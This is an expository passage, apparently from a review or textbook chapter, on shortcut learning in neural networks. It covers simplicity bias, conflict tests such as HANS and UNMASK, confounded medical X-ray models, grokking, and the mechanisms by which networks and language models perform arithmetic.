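The compression formula gives nearly the same ratio. A shortcut that fails on 5% of cases requires 0.29 excess bits per example, and one that fails on 1% requires 0.08, so the crossover comes 3.5 times later. The ratios are close because, for small λ, both results depend mainly on λ log(1/λ). This agreement makes it more plausible that gradient descent can behave like a compressor without computing code lengths, at least when the intended rule is perfectly accurate and the shortcut is nearly so.

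### Networks that kept the worse feature

Much early work on simplicity bias presented it as the reason networks generalise. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets to show how much it could harm generalisation instead. They measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a rule needs to get the best accuracy from that feature alone.

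In one dataset, each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 stacked on a photograph of a car or a truck, and either the digit or the vehicle was enough to predict the label. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using the digit alone, and replacing the vehicles at random left their outputs essentially unchanged. Yet one of the four reached 95.4% when trained on just the vehicles. In a synthetic dataset, a network used one simple feature and ignored 249 complex ones, any of which would have been enough to predict the label.

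Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with the compression account. The simple feature was uninformative for 10% of the examples, so a rule based on it could reach only 95% accuracy. The complex features arranged the two classes in seven alternating bands and were 100% accurate. Networks trained without the simple feature learned the complex ones perfectly, so there was enough data to learn them. When the simple feature was present, the networks relied on it alone and scored about 95% on test data.

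The models' accuracy on the training data was between 98% and nearly 100%, so they must have memorised many of the examples whose labels the simple feature didn't determine. Features that predicted the label perfectly were available throughout, and an ideal compressor would have switched to them once there was enough data to justify the extra bits needed to encode them.

We can't be sure that this point had come. The simple feature needs one extra bit on a tenth of the examples, or 0.1 bits per example on average, so switching to the bands would save 5,000 bits over 50,000 examples. A network might be able to learn the bands from that much data and still need more than 5,000 bits to describe them. Shah and colleagues didn't measure how many bits that description would take. Their result shows that enough data to learn a better rule may not be enough for compression to favour it, and it leaves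 open whether the networks failed as compressors.

Training several networks and combining their predictions didn't help, because all of them used the simple feature. Training on inputs altered to fool the network didn't help either.

### "Simple" depends on the learner

So far, "simple" has referred to few straight pieces, few training examples and a strong signal. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that "feature" has no general rigorous definition either, which is why so many demonstrations use artificial data. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) proposes a measure based on frequency, where a function is simple if its output changes slowly as the input changes. These measures may rank the same two strategies differently.

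Architecture also changes the ranking. Geirhos and colleagues' small network told stars from moons by their position in the picture. A convolutional network can also pick up position, from the padding around a picture's edges or from later layers that treat each position separately, although their footnote ruled this out. But using the same detectors across the whole picture makes position harder to exploit, so the shortcut should have a larger L. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reviews experiments in which non-linear networks, especially deep ones, were more biased towards shortcuts than linear models. According to *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), transformers, the architecture behind most language models, typically learn low-order interactions among their inputs before higher-order ones.

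There is some dispute about where the bias comes from. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* also describes work that found a bias towards simple functions in untrained networks with random weights, and traced it to how weights and activation functions combine. On that view, gradient descent inherits the bias instead of creating it. But the training procedure must contribute something, because changing it while keeping the same architecture and data can change which feature the network learns to use.

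In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) varied the learning rate, which is the step size of gradient descent. Across artificial and natural image datasets and several architectures, higher learning rates produced networks that relied more on the intended feature and less on the shortcut. In most experiments, they trained all the networks to 100% accuracy on the training data, so training accuracy did not show this difference.

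In their explanation, large steps quickly make a network's outputs larger. Suppose the network follows the shortcut and 2.5% of the examples conflict with it. If its margin is 3 on the matching examples and −3 on the conflicting ones, the conflicting examples supply about 34% of the total push on the weights. If the outputs double, the margins become 6 and −6, and the conflicting examples' share rises to 91%. These confident mistakes then dominate training and move the network away from the shortcut. With small steps this push is weaker, and the network can keep the shortcut and memorise the exceptions.

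Barsbey and colleagues found that accuracy on unbiased test data was strongly and positively correlated with the largest share of the loss that came from conflicting examples at any point in training. This supports the explanation but does not prove it, and they acknowledge that their account is incomplete.

The same mechanism may explain why Shah and colleagues saw no benefit from searching over step sizes in the experiment with seven bands. Their simple feature was uninformative on some examples but never indicated the wrong class, so a network that relied on it had no confident mistakes to learn from.

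The description-length formula can accommodate these findings, because Marty and colleagues define L relative to a learner, including its architecture and optimiser. But this makes the formula somewhat less useful, because we can't work out L by looking at the task and judging that backgrounds are simpler than birds, and a value measured with one training recipe may be wrong for another.

Earlier training should matter for the same reason. A network that has already learned to recognise outlines needs fewer new examples to recognise birds by shape. If this cut the robust rule's L from 9,000 to 3,000 bits in the invented case, the rule would overtake the shortcut at 12,500 examples instead of 50,000. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining works this way but didn't test it.

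The formula also does not account for training time. It compares finished networks, but some networks, such as those trained on modular addition, can change strategy long after they have fitted every training example.

### Making an estimate for Waterbirds

For a new task, an investigator can begin by listing the features that might predict the label and counting how often each is right in the training data. These counts give D without any training. Finding L requires, at a minimum, training the same kind of network on each feature separately, using the real training recipe, and comparing how many examples the network needs to learn each one.

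The counts in the Waterbirds training set, which consists of birds pasted onto photographs of land and water, are enough to calculate how well a rule could predict the type of bird from the background alone. Landbirds make up 3,498 of the 3,554 birds on land backgrounds, and waterbirds make up 1,057 of the 1,241 on water. The best rule that uses only the background therefore has a log loss of about 0.24 bits per picture, or roughly 1,170 bits over the whole set of 4,795.

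If shape determines the label perfectly, the formula favours the shape rule only if describing it takes less than 1,170 bits more than describing the background rule. A randomly initialised network probably needs far more than that to distinguish many kinds of waterbird from many kinds of landbird, but a pretrained network might stay within the limit. Ten times as many pictures in the same proportions would raise the limit to 11,700 bits, while removing the 240 pictures with mismatched backgrounds would reduce it to zero.

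A network near a crossover would use both features, which could explain why the network scored 60% on the minority pictures after ordinary training. Another possible explanation is that it relied on something missing from the list, such as feather colour. In that case, even a careful estimate of L for background and shape would give the wrong forecast.

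## Testing for shortcuts by changing the inputs

A test on altered inputs checks the trained network itself, rather than estimating which strategy training favours. The idea is older than machine learning. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that he relied on his questioners' subtle facial expressions and couldn't answer when he couldn't see a face. Researchers now use his name for models that rely on shortcuts.

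### How a conflict test works

1. Name the suspected feature and the answer it favours.
2. Build inputs in which the feature favours a wrong answer, and comparable inputs in which it favours the right one.
3. Take individual inputs and change only the feature, so that the right answer stays the same.
4. Make an irrelevant change of about the same size to the same inputs.
5. Compare how far accuracy falls after each change.

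Suppose a network labels 95% of a set of bird pictures correctly. Researchers cut out each bird and paste it onto a new background of the same type, such as a different lake, and accuracy falls to 92%. They then paste the birds onto backgrounds of the opposite type, and accuracy falls to 62%. Cutting and pasting accounts for about 3 points of the loss, and the type of background for the other 30. Without the same-type swap as a control, the researchers would have attributed all 33 points to the background type.

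If a task has more than two labels, a network that follows the shortcut should give the particular wrong answer that the shortcut favours. If its errors are scattered across all the labels, the altered inputs may just be hard to read.

### Horses with a photographer's tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two systems on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that applies a linear rule to a statistical summary of small patches of a picture. They were about equally good at finding horses. Average precision, which measures how well a system ranks horse pictures above the rest, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

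The team then made heatmaps, which divide a system's output score among the picture's pixels. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's were brightest in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag there, which researchers had not noticed in years of using the benchmark.

A heatmap only suggests a feature to test, so the team edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture that the older classifier had labelled correctly, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier labelled the picture a horse. The second edit is more convincing, because removing something can damage a picture in other ways, while adding a tag doesn't make a car look more like a horse. Removing the tag barely changed the neural network's output.

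The older classifier, not the network, therefore used this well-known shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the network's earlier training on ImageNet, a much larger collection that includes zebras and sorrel horses, so it already had detectors for the animals themselves.

### X-rays that reveal the hospital

Researchers cannot always edit the suspected feature out of the input. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana. A network that could identify which hospital system an image came from would therefore have a lot of information about the likely diagnosis.

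The performance measure was AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH images reached 0.931 on new images from the two systems together, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. It scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within NIH alone.

The combined AUC can exceed the AUC at either hospital because most of the comparisons are between hospitals. From the published counts, about 73% of random pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without have the pneumonia patient at Mount Sinai and the other at NIH. A rule that uses only the hospital, and nothing about the lungs, ranks all of these correctly. It ties on the 25% of pairs from the same hospital, which count as half right, and gets the remaining 2% wrong, for an AUC of about 0.73 + 0.13 = 0.86. Zech and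 colleagues ran such a rule on their test set and got 0.861.

They also trained a network to identify the hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Like a successful probe, this shows that the information is available, but not that the pneumonia network used it. To test whether it did, they changed the training data. They assembled cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the cases were split between the systems. When both systems had the same pneumonia rate, the network performed about equally well on internal and Indiana images. When the rates differed tenfold, the network did better than the balanced one on internal images, but not on Indiana images.

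This is good evidence that unequal rates inflated the internal score. It doesn't identify the marks on the image that revealed the hospital, and Zech and colleagues acknowledge that other differences between hospitals may have contributed. The Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the study could easily have missed a moderate loss of performance there.

### Word overlap from suspicion to test

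Text is easier to edit, and researchers have now applied every step of the procedure to one suspected shortcut in natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis. If it does, the right answer is "entailment".

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen suspected that models answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. They counted such pairs in MNLI, a standard training set of 392,702 examples. The rule was right for 2,158 of these pairs and wrong for 261, an accuracy of about 89%. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contained a negation and the hypothesis did not, so a model could handle those with a second rule about negation.

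The HANS test set contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. It covers the word-overlap shortcut and two narrower versions of it, in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete grammatical unit within it. The shortcut predicts "entailment" for every pair, but that is the right answer for only half of them. For instance, "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't imply "The doctor paid the actor". The team chose nouns that were plausible with every verb, so that a model couldn't use a sentence's absurdity to find the answer. They also used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in MNLI in each grammatical pattern the test required.

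The researchers tested four models, including BERT, a Google language model they had trained further on MNLI. BERT scored 84.1% on MNLI's test set. On HANS, all four models were almost always right when the answer was "entailment", but they scored below 10% in most of the conflicting categories, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT scored 39% on one type of conflicting pair and 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object. Other tests had shown that BERT can distinguish subjects from objects, so that information was probably available to it but didn't affect its answers here.

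*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests what happens when word overlap is removed from a given sentence pair, which HANS doesn't show because it compares different sentences. Ravuru and Srivastava used GPT-4o to reword pairs in which more than half the words of the shorter sentence also appeared in the other, removing the overlap while keeping the relation between the sentences. Over 188 such pairs, BERT's probability for "entailment" fell by an average of 13 points. GPT-4o also removed other suspected features if they were present, so 13 points is an upper limit on the effect of overlap alone.

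The two results are consistent. In HANS, overlap was usually enough to make BERT answer "entailment", even when that was wrong. But removing the overlap only partly reduced BERT's confidence, so BERT must also have had other evidence for entailment. A test that only removed the overlap would have made the shortcut look fairly minor.

The half of HANS where the shortcut gives the right answer shares its vocabulary and style with the half where it gives the wrong one, so odd wording alone can't explain why models did well on the first and badly on the second. Crowd workers scored 76% on a sample of HANS, well below the 92% the same population reached on MNLI, so the sentences are harder. But they did about equally well on both halves, scoring 75% when the answer was "entailment" and 77% when it wasn't. Three linguists averaged 97%.

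When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the training set, most of the models did very well on HANS. This suggests that the models had learned the shortcut more because of their original training data than because they couldn't represent the right rule.

### Finding candidates automatically

McCoy and colleagues had to think of word overlap themselves, but UNMASK automates this step. Ravuru and Srivastava gave GPT-4o batches of MNLI examples without their labels and asked it for surface patterns that might go with a particular answer. GPT-4o wrote each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair of sentences, for example by checking whether the hypothesis contains "never" or "not".

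This produced 625 candidates. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172. The researchers then ran each pattern over 5,000 examples, kept those that were associated with a label in both one part of the data and a held-out part, and selected ten. These included three versions of word overlap, as well as negation words, which are associated with "contradiction".

An association in the data doesn't show that a model relies on it, so there are two more checks. The first uses examples where the pattern is present but its favoured answer is wrong, and tests whether the model gives that answer more often than when the pattern is absent. All ten patterns passed this check. In the second, the rewording test, GPT-4o removes the pattern, code confirms that it is gone, and a different language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the right answer hasn't changed. A pattern counts as a shortcut if removing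 it lowers the probability of its favoured answer by more than 3 points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

Nine of the ten patterns passed this test on BERT, and six on RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining. The results were the same for all three seeds. Removing negation words lowered BERT's probability for "contradiction" by about 8 points. Three other patterns linked to "contradiction" affected BERT but not RoBERTa. Both models had trained on the same MNLI data, so counting associations in that data could not have predicted the difference.

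The pattern that failed on both models had the strongest association. It combines a word such as "always" in the premise with one such as "never" in the hypothesis. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the models probably don't use it, but they tested it on only 27 reworded pairs, and the average fall was 7.4 points, nearly as large as for negation words. This evidence is too weak to rule out that the models use it.

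They also ran UNMASK on film reviews, where the patterns it found were words like "excellent" and "terrible". None of the 13 patterns they could test passed, and the average shifts were below 1 point. This shows that rewording a text doesn't by itself move a model's answer very far. A closer comparison would paraphrase the MNLI pairs just as heavily but keep their overlap.

UNMASK measures how much a model relies on a feature, but someone who understands the task has to judge whether that feature is a shortcut. On a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, removing racial or ethnic identifiers lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by about 48 points. Most people would call that a shortcut. Removing words such as "idiot" lowered it by 67 points, but insults are part of what makes a comment toxic.

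### Larger and newer language models

Word overlap still misleads models larger than the 2019 BERT. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, report HANS scores for several of them after ordinary training. Half of HANS agrees with the shortcut, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. A model that scores 75% may have got only half of the conflicting pairs right, if it got all the agreeing pairs right. The last column of the table gives the minimum share of conflicting pairs that each model got right.

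| Model | Source | HANS accuracy | Minimum accuracy on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Ravuru and Srivastava | 52.4% | 5% |
| RoBERTa-base | Ravuru and Srivastava | 74.5% | 49% |
| BERT-large | Korakakis and colleagues | 73.8% | 48% |
| RoBERTa-large | Korakakis and colleagues | 74.7% | 49% |
| T5-3B (3 billion weights) | Korakakis and colleagues | 78.9% | 58% |

The two papers used different training recipes, so small differences between the rows mean little. Model size and pretraining seem to help, but T5-3B still got about a fifth of the test examples wrong. A training method that mixes features from atypical examples into typical ones raised its score to 84.5%.

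All of these models were trained on a single task with labelled examples. Chat models are harder to test, because their training data are too large and varied for anyone to list the associations in them. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) made the most relevant measurement in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models on short factual questions, asking each question ten times and taking the most common answer. To estimate how strongly the model associated the things named in the question with those named in that answer, they measured how often these appeared together in Wikipedia articles.

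As the association grew stronger, the models became more confident in their wrong answers and repeated them more consistently. Methods for detecting false answers also worked less well, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the strongest associations. The team could run these methods in full only on the smaller models.

Wang and colleagues didn't change the associations, so this isn't a conflict test. Names that often appear together may also belong to better-known subjects, and models may be more confident about those subjects for other reasons. In a separate experiment with invented people, the team controlled the probability that a person's surname determined facts such as birth city, and trained small models on the resulting biographies. As that probability rose, false answers became harder to detect, and training the models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people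 became less effective. Models with a billion weights did no better than smaller ones. The experiment supports the explanation, but the evidence that the explanation applies to GPT-5 is still correlational, and OpenAI has since released stronger models.

### How the test can mislead

An altered input can be unnatural in ways unrelated to the suspected feature. Some HANS sentences are odd, such as "The lawyer by the actor ran". When the oddness causes the model's errors, accuracy also falls after irrelevant changes, and people make the same errors.

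Edits can also change the right answer unnoticed. A human reviewer checked 50 of UNMASK's reworded sentence pairs and found that the answer had changed in five, for example where "never" had become "rarely". If the model's probability had fallen from one to zero in each of the five, these alone would have produced an average fall of 10 points, more than the effect of the negation words. An effect that large is unlikely because the five were borderline cases. Still, small shifts are weaker evidence than large ones, and researchers can find such errors by reading a sample of the edits.

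A conflict test also can't find a shortcut that nobody has thought of. The neural network that ignored the copyright tag used a different shortcut. It needed square pictures, so the software filled in the edges of the others by repeating their border pixels. For aeroplanes, this filling was usually plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they inspected heatmaps by hand for all 20 kinds of object. They found it only after a program had grouped similar heatmaps together, and they confirmed that changing the filling strongly affected the network's output. UNMASK has a different limitation. It can't find anything that can't be expressed in a line of code, such as a writing style.

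A shortcut that no one has identified may lower accuracy on data from a new source, as one did with the Indiana X-rays. But if the shortcut also works on the new data, accuracy won't drop and the test won't detect it.

Heatmaps can mislead even when they point to the right area, because different methods measure different things. Lapuschkin and colleagues applied two methods to networks learning the game Breakout, in which a player can dig a tunnel through a wall of bricks. One method divided the output score among the pixels and showed the tunnel becoming more important as training went on. The other measured how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. It gave the tunnel no weight at any stage and highlighted the area around the ball instead of the ball itself. Someone with only the second kind of map could have concluded that the networks ignored the tunnel. A heatmap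 may be misleading if another method disagrees with it, or if researchers can alter the highlighted region without changing the output.

Finally, a model may have trained on the test. McCoy and colleagues published HANS in 2019, so the web text used to train later models may include it. Their retraining experiments show how training on similar examples can affect results on new ones. They left some sentence types out of the extra training examples and tested BERT on those. It did well on some, but scored 0% on passive sentences where the right answer was "entailment", probably because the training set still included many passives with the opposite answer. BERT may have learned to give that answer whenever the premise was passive, replacing the old shortcut with a new one. A model that has only learned the test will do well on the published items and unevenly on new sentence types that test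 for the same shortcut, so investigators need to write some new items and keep them private.

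## Working out how a network calculates

Changing a network's inputs can show which features it relies on, but not how it turns them into an answer. Arithmetic is a good place to study this because anyone can check the answers and we already know several methods for producing them. Researchers have found that small networks trained on one kind of sum learned a compact method that works for every pair of numbers they can take as input, while language models trained on general text combine many rules of thumb.

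### Addition on a circle

Modular addition wraps round, like the hours on a clock. Modulo 7, the only numbers are 0 to 6, and 3 + 5 = 1, because 8 is one more than 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 and worked out its method from its weights.

The network represents each number as a point on a circle and stores the cosine and sine of its angle. Modulo 7, one step around the circle is 360/7 = 51.4 degrees. The number 3 is therefore at 154.3 degrees, with cosine −0.90 and sine 0.43, and 5 is at 257.1 degrees, with cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97. To add them, the network needs the point whose angle is the sum of these two angles. Two trigonometric identities give its coordinates:

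cosine of the sum = (−0.90 × −0.22) − (0.43 × −0.97) = 0.62

sine of the sum = (0.43 × −0.22) + (−0.90 × −0.97) = 0.78

The two angles add up to 411.4 degrees. This is a full turn of 360 degrees plus 51.4 degrees, so it lands on the point for the number 1 without an extra step for wrapping.

The network then gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle of one step. The right answer scores 1, and the others score lower the further they are from it around the circle. On a single circle the margin is fairly small, because the closest wrong answers, 0 and 2, both score 0.62. The network therefore uses several circles and adds up the scores. Consecutive numbers are one step apart on the first circle below, two steps on the second and three on the third.

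| Answer to 3 + 5 (mod 7) | One step apart | Two steps apart | Three steps apart | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |

The network that adds modulo 113 uses five of the 56 available circles. A wrong answer that scores well on one of these circles scores badly on another.

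### Testing the formula by ablation

A formula can match a network's outputs and still describe the wrong computation, so Nanda and colleagues tested theirs by altering the network. They replaced the activations of 433 of its 512 neurons with the values that simple wave formulas predicted. The loss rose by only 3%, and accuracy didn't change.

They then removed parts of the outputs. Removing any one of the five circles' contributions made the loss much worse, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. Finally, they tested the ten directions in the neurons' activations that carry the cosine and sine for each circle. Keeping only these directions halved the loss. Removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among 113 answers.

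The percentages are changes to a tiny loss, about 0.0000002, so the improvements made no practical difference. The evidence is strong because the five circles are both necessary and close to sufficient, whereas many ablation studies show only that removing a part does damage.

The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and gets nearly all the others right, as the formula predicts. But it has a separate learned entry for each number from 0 to 112, so it can't accept 113 or any larger number as an input. It would also need new training to add modulo 100.

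### Grokking

In some small networks, accuracy on test examples rises long after accuracy on the training examples has reached 100%. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported and named this effect in *Grokking* (2022). In the modular-addition network, test accuracy stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data and then climbed to nearly 100%.

Nanda and colleagues found that the circular method had been developing for a long time, even though the change looks sudden from outside. They made two measurements on each of several saved copies of the network from earlier in training. For one, they kept only the final network's five circles in the outputs and measured how well the network performed. For the other, they removed those circles and measured how well it still performed on the training pairs. Removing the circles would hardly affect a network that had memorised its answers.

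For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training answers. Until about pass 9,400, it then increasingly used the circular method for the training pairs, while its accuracy on both training and test pairs barely changed. Over the next 4,600 passes it discarded the memorised answers, and test accuracy jumped only then. Memorisation had probably been interfering with the circular method on new pairs.

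Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, seems to drive the switch. The networks didn't grok without it or some other form of regularisation. Barez and colleagues describe an explanation in which a memorising mechanism and a general one compete, and weight decay favours whichever gets the same results with smaller weights. This resembles the description-length formula, since a list of memorised sums gets longer with every training example and a general method doesn't. The explanation also correctly predicted "ungrokking", where a network that has learned the general method goes back to memorising when trained further on a much smaller set of examples.

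Grokking doesn't always happen, even on these tasks. With enough training data, the modular-addition networks improved on training and test pairs together. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. Changing the size of the starting weights was enough to control whether it happened.

A network with perfect training accuracy may still be changing its strategy, and its test accuracy may not reflect this for thousands of steps. Nanda and colleagues could track the change with internal measurements, but only because they already knew which five circles the finished network would use. They could not predict when test accuracy would jump.

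### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that a small change to the design of attention led to what looked like a different method. Attention is the part of a transformer that sets how much information to take from each position in the input. It can multiply one quantity by another, which is useful for the products in the trigonometric identities. A network with ordinary attention behaved as the circular method predicts, and the paper calls this method the clock.

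In another network, they fixed the attention so that it always gave the two numbers equal weight. This network was also 100% accurate, but it averaged the two points instead of adding their angles. Modulo 7, the midpoint between 3 and 5 is 0.62 of the way from the circle's centre to its edge. The other pairs that sum to 1 have midpoints at different distances (0.90 for 0 and 1, 0.22 for 2 and 6, and 1 for 4 and 4), but they all lie on one straight line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, and the regions around the lines look like slices of pizza. The network can find the answer from the line nearest the midpoint.

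The pizza method's score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second part is the clock's score. The first part is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which shrinks when the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. The pizza method with only one circle should therefore fail on those pairs. When Zhong and colleagues left the fixed-attention network with one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero for some differences between a and b. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%. The ordinary network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference.

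In the fixed-attention network with one circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in outputs, and the clock formula explained about 75%. A researcher who had tested only the clock formula might well have accepted it and attributed the remaining variation to noise. Because the formulas share a term, each gives a fair description of a network that uses the other, and only the pattern of errors clearly distinguishes them.

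Neither formula covers most of the networks the team trained. By their criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work.

### Whether they are one algorithm

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of the same algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which breaks a problem about one large number into problems about its factors. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and only 10 is in both groups.

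A neuron that responds to part of a circle similarly narrows the answer to a group of numbers that are close together on that circle. Different circles put different numbers next to each other, so the groups overlap at the right answer. According to their theory, the number of circles a network needs grows with the logarithm of the modulus, so raising the modulus from 100 to 10,000 should only double the number of circles. The number of circles in trained clock, pizza and simpler networks closely followed a logarithmic curve.

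This claim allows the details to differ, just as two programs can run the same search with different data structures. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) went further and argued that the clock doesn't arise naturally at all. They grouped the neurons that share a circle and examined the signals entering them, including in two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. These inputs should form the rim of a circle under the clock account and a filled disc under the pizza account. In both networks they formed a filled disc, and two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation. A network that received the two numbers side by side rather than combined had a doughnut-shaped arrangement that earlier work hadn't described.

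This is good evidence against the original clock account because it comes from the networks that account was meant to explain, but it doesn't fully settle the matter. The disc is in the first layer of neurons, and it doesn't by itself explain why losing circles made the fixed-attention network, but not the ordinary one, fail at particular differences. McCracken and colleagues also found that later layers of deeper transformers contain waves in a + b, as well as separate waves in a and b. The two papers share their lead authors, so it would help if another group checked the result.

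The dispute also affects the account of the modulo-113 network. Nanda and colleagues described its neurons with products of waves, but McCracken and colleagues found that simple sums of waves fit first-layer neurons well. The ablations therefore support the formula for the final scores more firmly than they support any particular account of how the network computes them. The method makes no difference to someone who only wants to know whether the network will add correctly, but it would matter to someone who planned to shrink the network by removing circles, because it would affect which pairs of numbers the smaller network got wrong.

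### How language models do ordinary sums

A language model learns arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "226 − 68 =" to study four models, mainly Llama3-8B, an open Meta model with 8 billion weights. Llama3-8B treats each number up to 1,000 as a single unit of text, so it had to produce the whole answer in one step without writing down any working.

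The team used activation patching to find the components involved. They ran a different sum, such as 21 + 17, and copied its activations into the run on 226 − 68, one component at a time. A component counted as involved if copying its activations made the model less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38.

Only a few of the model's attention heads, the units that move information between positions, had much effect on the answer. Three of them copied the first number, the operator and the second number to the position of the equals sign. Layers of neurons in the second half of the model then produced the answer, which researchers could read at that position with a probe from layer 16 onwards. Researchers call such a set of components a circuit. When they held everything outside the circuit at its average activation, the right answer kept 96% of its relative strength. About 200 neurons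 in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough to keep that figure high.

The team plotted what made these neurons respond and found recognisable rules. Some neurons respond when one of the numbers, or the result, falls within a range. Others respond when a number leaves a particular remainder (for example, when the first number is even), when digits fit a pattern, or when the two numbers are equal. A program then compared the prompts that activated each neuron most with the prompts that fitted each rule. If at least 60% matched, the neuron counted as an example of the rule. This classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. A 60% match is fairly loose, so the rules may not describe the neurons precisely.

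### Following 226 − 68

When the model computes 226 − 68, one neuron in the first layer of neurons responds to 226 because it is above 100, and another responds to 68 because it ends in 8. The attention heads copy this information to the equals sign. In layer 24, a neuron that responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 raises the scores of the answers in that range.

That neuron can't distinguish 158 from 171, so the model needs others. Suppose a second neuron raises every answer from 130 to 160, a third raises every answer ending in 8, and each of the three adds one point. Then 158 gets three points and every other number gets at most two. For example, 168 is outside the second neuron's range, 148 is outside the first neuron's range, and 155 doesn't end in 8. Without the third neuron, 158 would tie with ten other answers. The real model has many more neurons, which add different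 amounts.

Two ablation experiments support this account. In the first, the team removed all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on sums that fitted the rule fell by an average of 29% from a starting level of about 95%, and it fell by less on other sums. The loss was only partial because other rules still favoured the right answer and some neurons failed to respond to sums that fitted their rule. In the second, the team took one sum at a time and removed neurons from several of the rules that applied to it. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply.

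The model's mistakes are harder to explain. Nikankin and colleagues expected it to fail where it had too few rules, but in a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the wrong ones had more applicable neurons on average, though those neurons added slightly less to the right answer's score. Counting the rules that apply to a sum therefore isn't enough to predict whether the model will get it wrong. Because the team built the circuit from sums the model got right, the 96% figure doesn't measure how well the circuit accounts for the errors.

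Pythia-6.9B's developers published copies of the model from throughout training. The rules were already the main source of correct answers in the copy from step 23,000, the earliest one tested that was good at arithmetic. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero in every copy up to step 143,000. The model did not replace the rules with a general method, as happens in grokking.

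In both the language models and the modular-addition networks, many components each give a partial clue, and the right answer is the one on which the clues agree. Other researchers have found wave-like features in language models' addition, and Nikankin and colleagues regard these features as one part of the mechanism. The two kinds of network differ mainly in coverage. One formula determines all the modular network's clues, so they agree for every pair of numbers, whereas the language model's rules are separate and each can be missing or unreliable in some part of the range.

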